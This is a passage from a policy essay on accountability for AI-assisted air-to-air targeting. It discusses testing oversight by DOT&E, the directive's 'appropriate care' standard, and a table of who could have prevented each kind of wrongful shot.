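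The Senate committee's bill would help more. It would create a store of data on failures and near misses, where a pilot's refusal that saved a friend would be very useful to record. It would also make DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, responsible for checking that these systems work in realistic conditions. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. A planted-error test needs simulator time, many pilots and people to analyze the results, so the office might well leave it out after such a cut.

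### Who answers for a wrong shot

Suppose an operator on the early-warning aircraft labels a friendly aircraft hostile, the F-22 pilot approves the shot, and the wingman fires. The defense official quoted by NOTUS placed responsibility for lawful use on the human operator, which here would mean the pilot. That rule is clear and gives the pilot a strong reason to check the label, but it is fair only if the pilot could have checked it.

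The directive spreads responsibility more widely by requiring "appropriate care" from anyone who authorizes the use of a weapon, directs its use or operates it. That clearly includes the pilot and the commander. It might not include the early-warning operator, who only labeled a track, although that person is legally expected to take care too. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the June memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command. But the memorandum's section on accountability deals with free speech, surveillance and privacy, and does not mention attacks on the wrong target. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep lethal force under human authority.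 The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" rules out blaming the drone but does not specify which person is responsible.

A fairer approach starts with what each person could have known and changed.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The early-warning operator overlooked a valid IFF reply | The operator |
| The early-warning crew knew that their IFF was failing and did not warn the pilot | The crew and their commander |
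| Fusion software counted one report twice, and no display showed it | The people who built, tested and accepted the software |
| The pilot saw a friendly position report beside the target and approved anyway | The pilot |
| The pilot approved the right track, but the wingman switched to another when the two crossed | The people who built, tested and accepted the wingman's software |
| A commander gave one pilot more tracks than anyone could check | The commander |

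Real cases usually combine several rows, so each person can blame the others. After the 1994 shootdown, no court convicted anyone. To prevent such blame-shifting, a force could name one commander in advance who must explain the whole chain after any wrong shot, whoever made the mistake. That duty is separate from punishment, since the commander may have done nothing wrong. The commander would have the power to get the records from every aircraft and a strong reason to ask beforehand whether the pilot can check anything.

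Someone may also accept responsibility voluntarily, as Ramos did by immediately telling the commander that it was "my decision and my responsibility". That was honorable and probably made it easier for others to be honest. But it isn't evidence that a pilot judged, because a pilot who had merely endorsed a label could say the same words.

Punishing pilots for every friend they hit, even when no check could have exposed the wrong label, will also make them refuse more shots to protect themselves. Without better information, those extra refusals will be close to random, like those of the pilot who saved 5 friends and let 95 enemies go.
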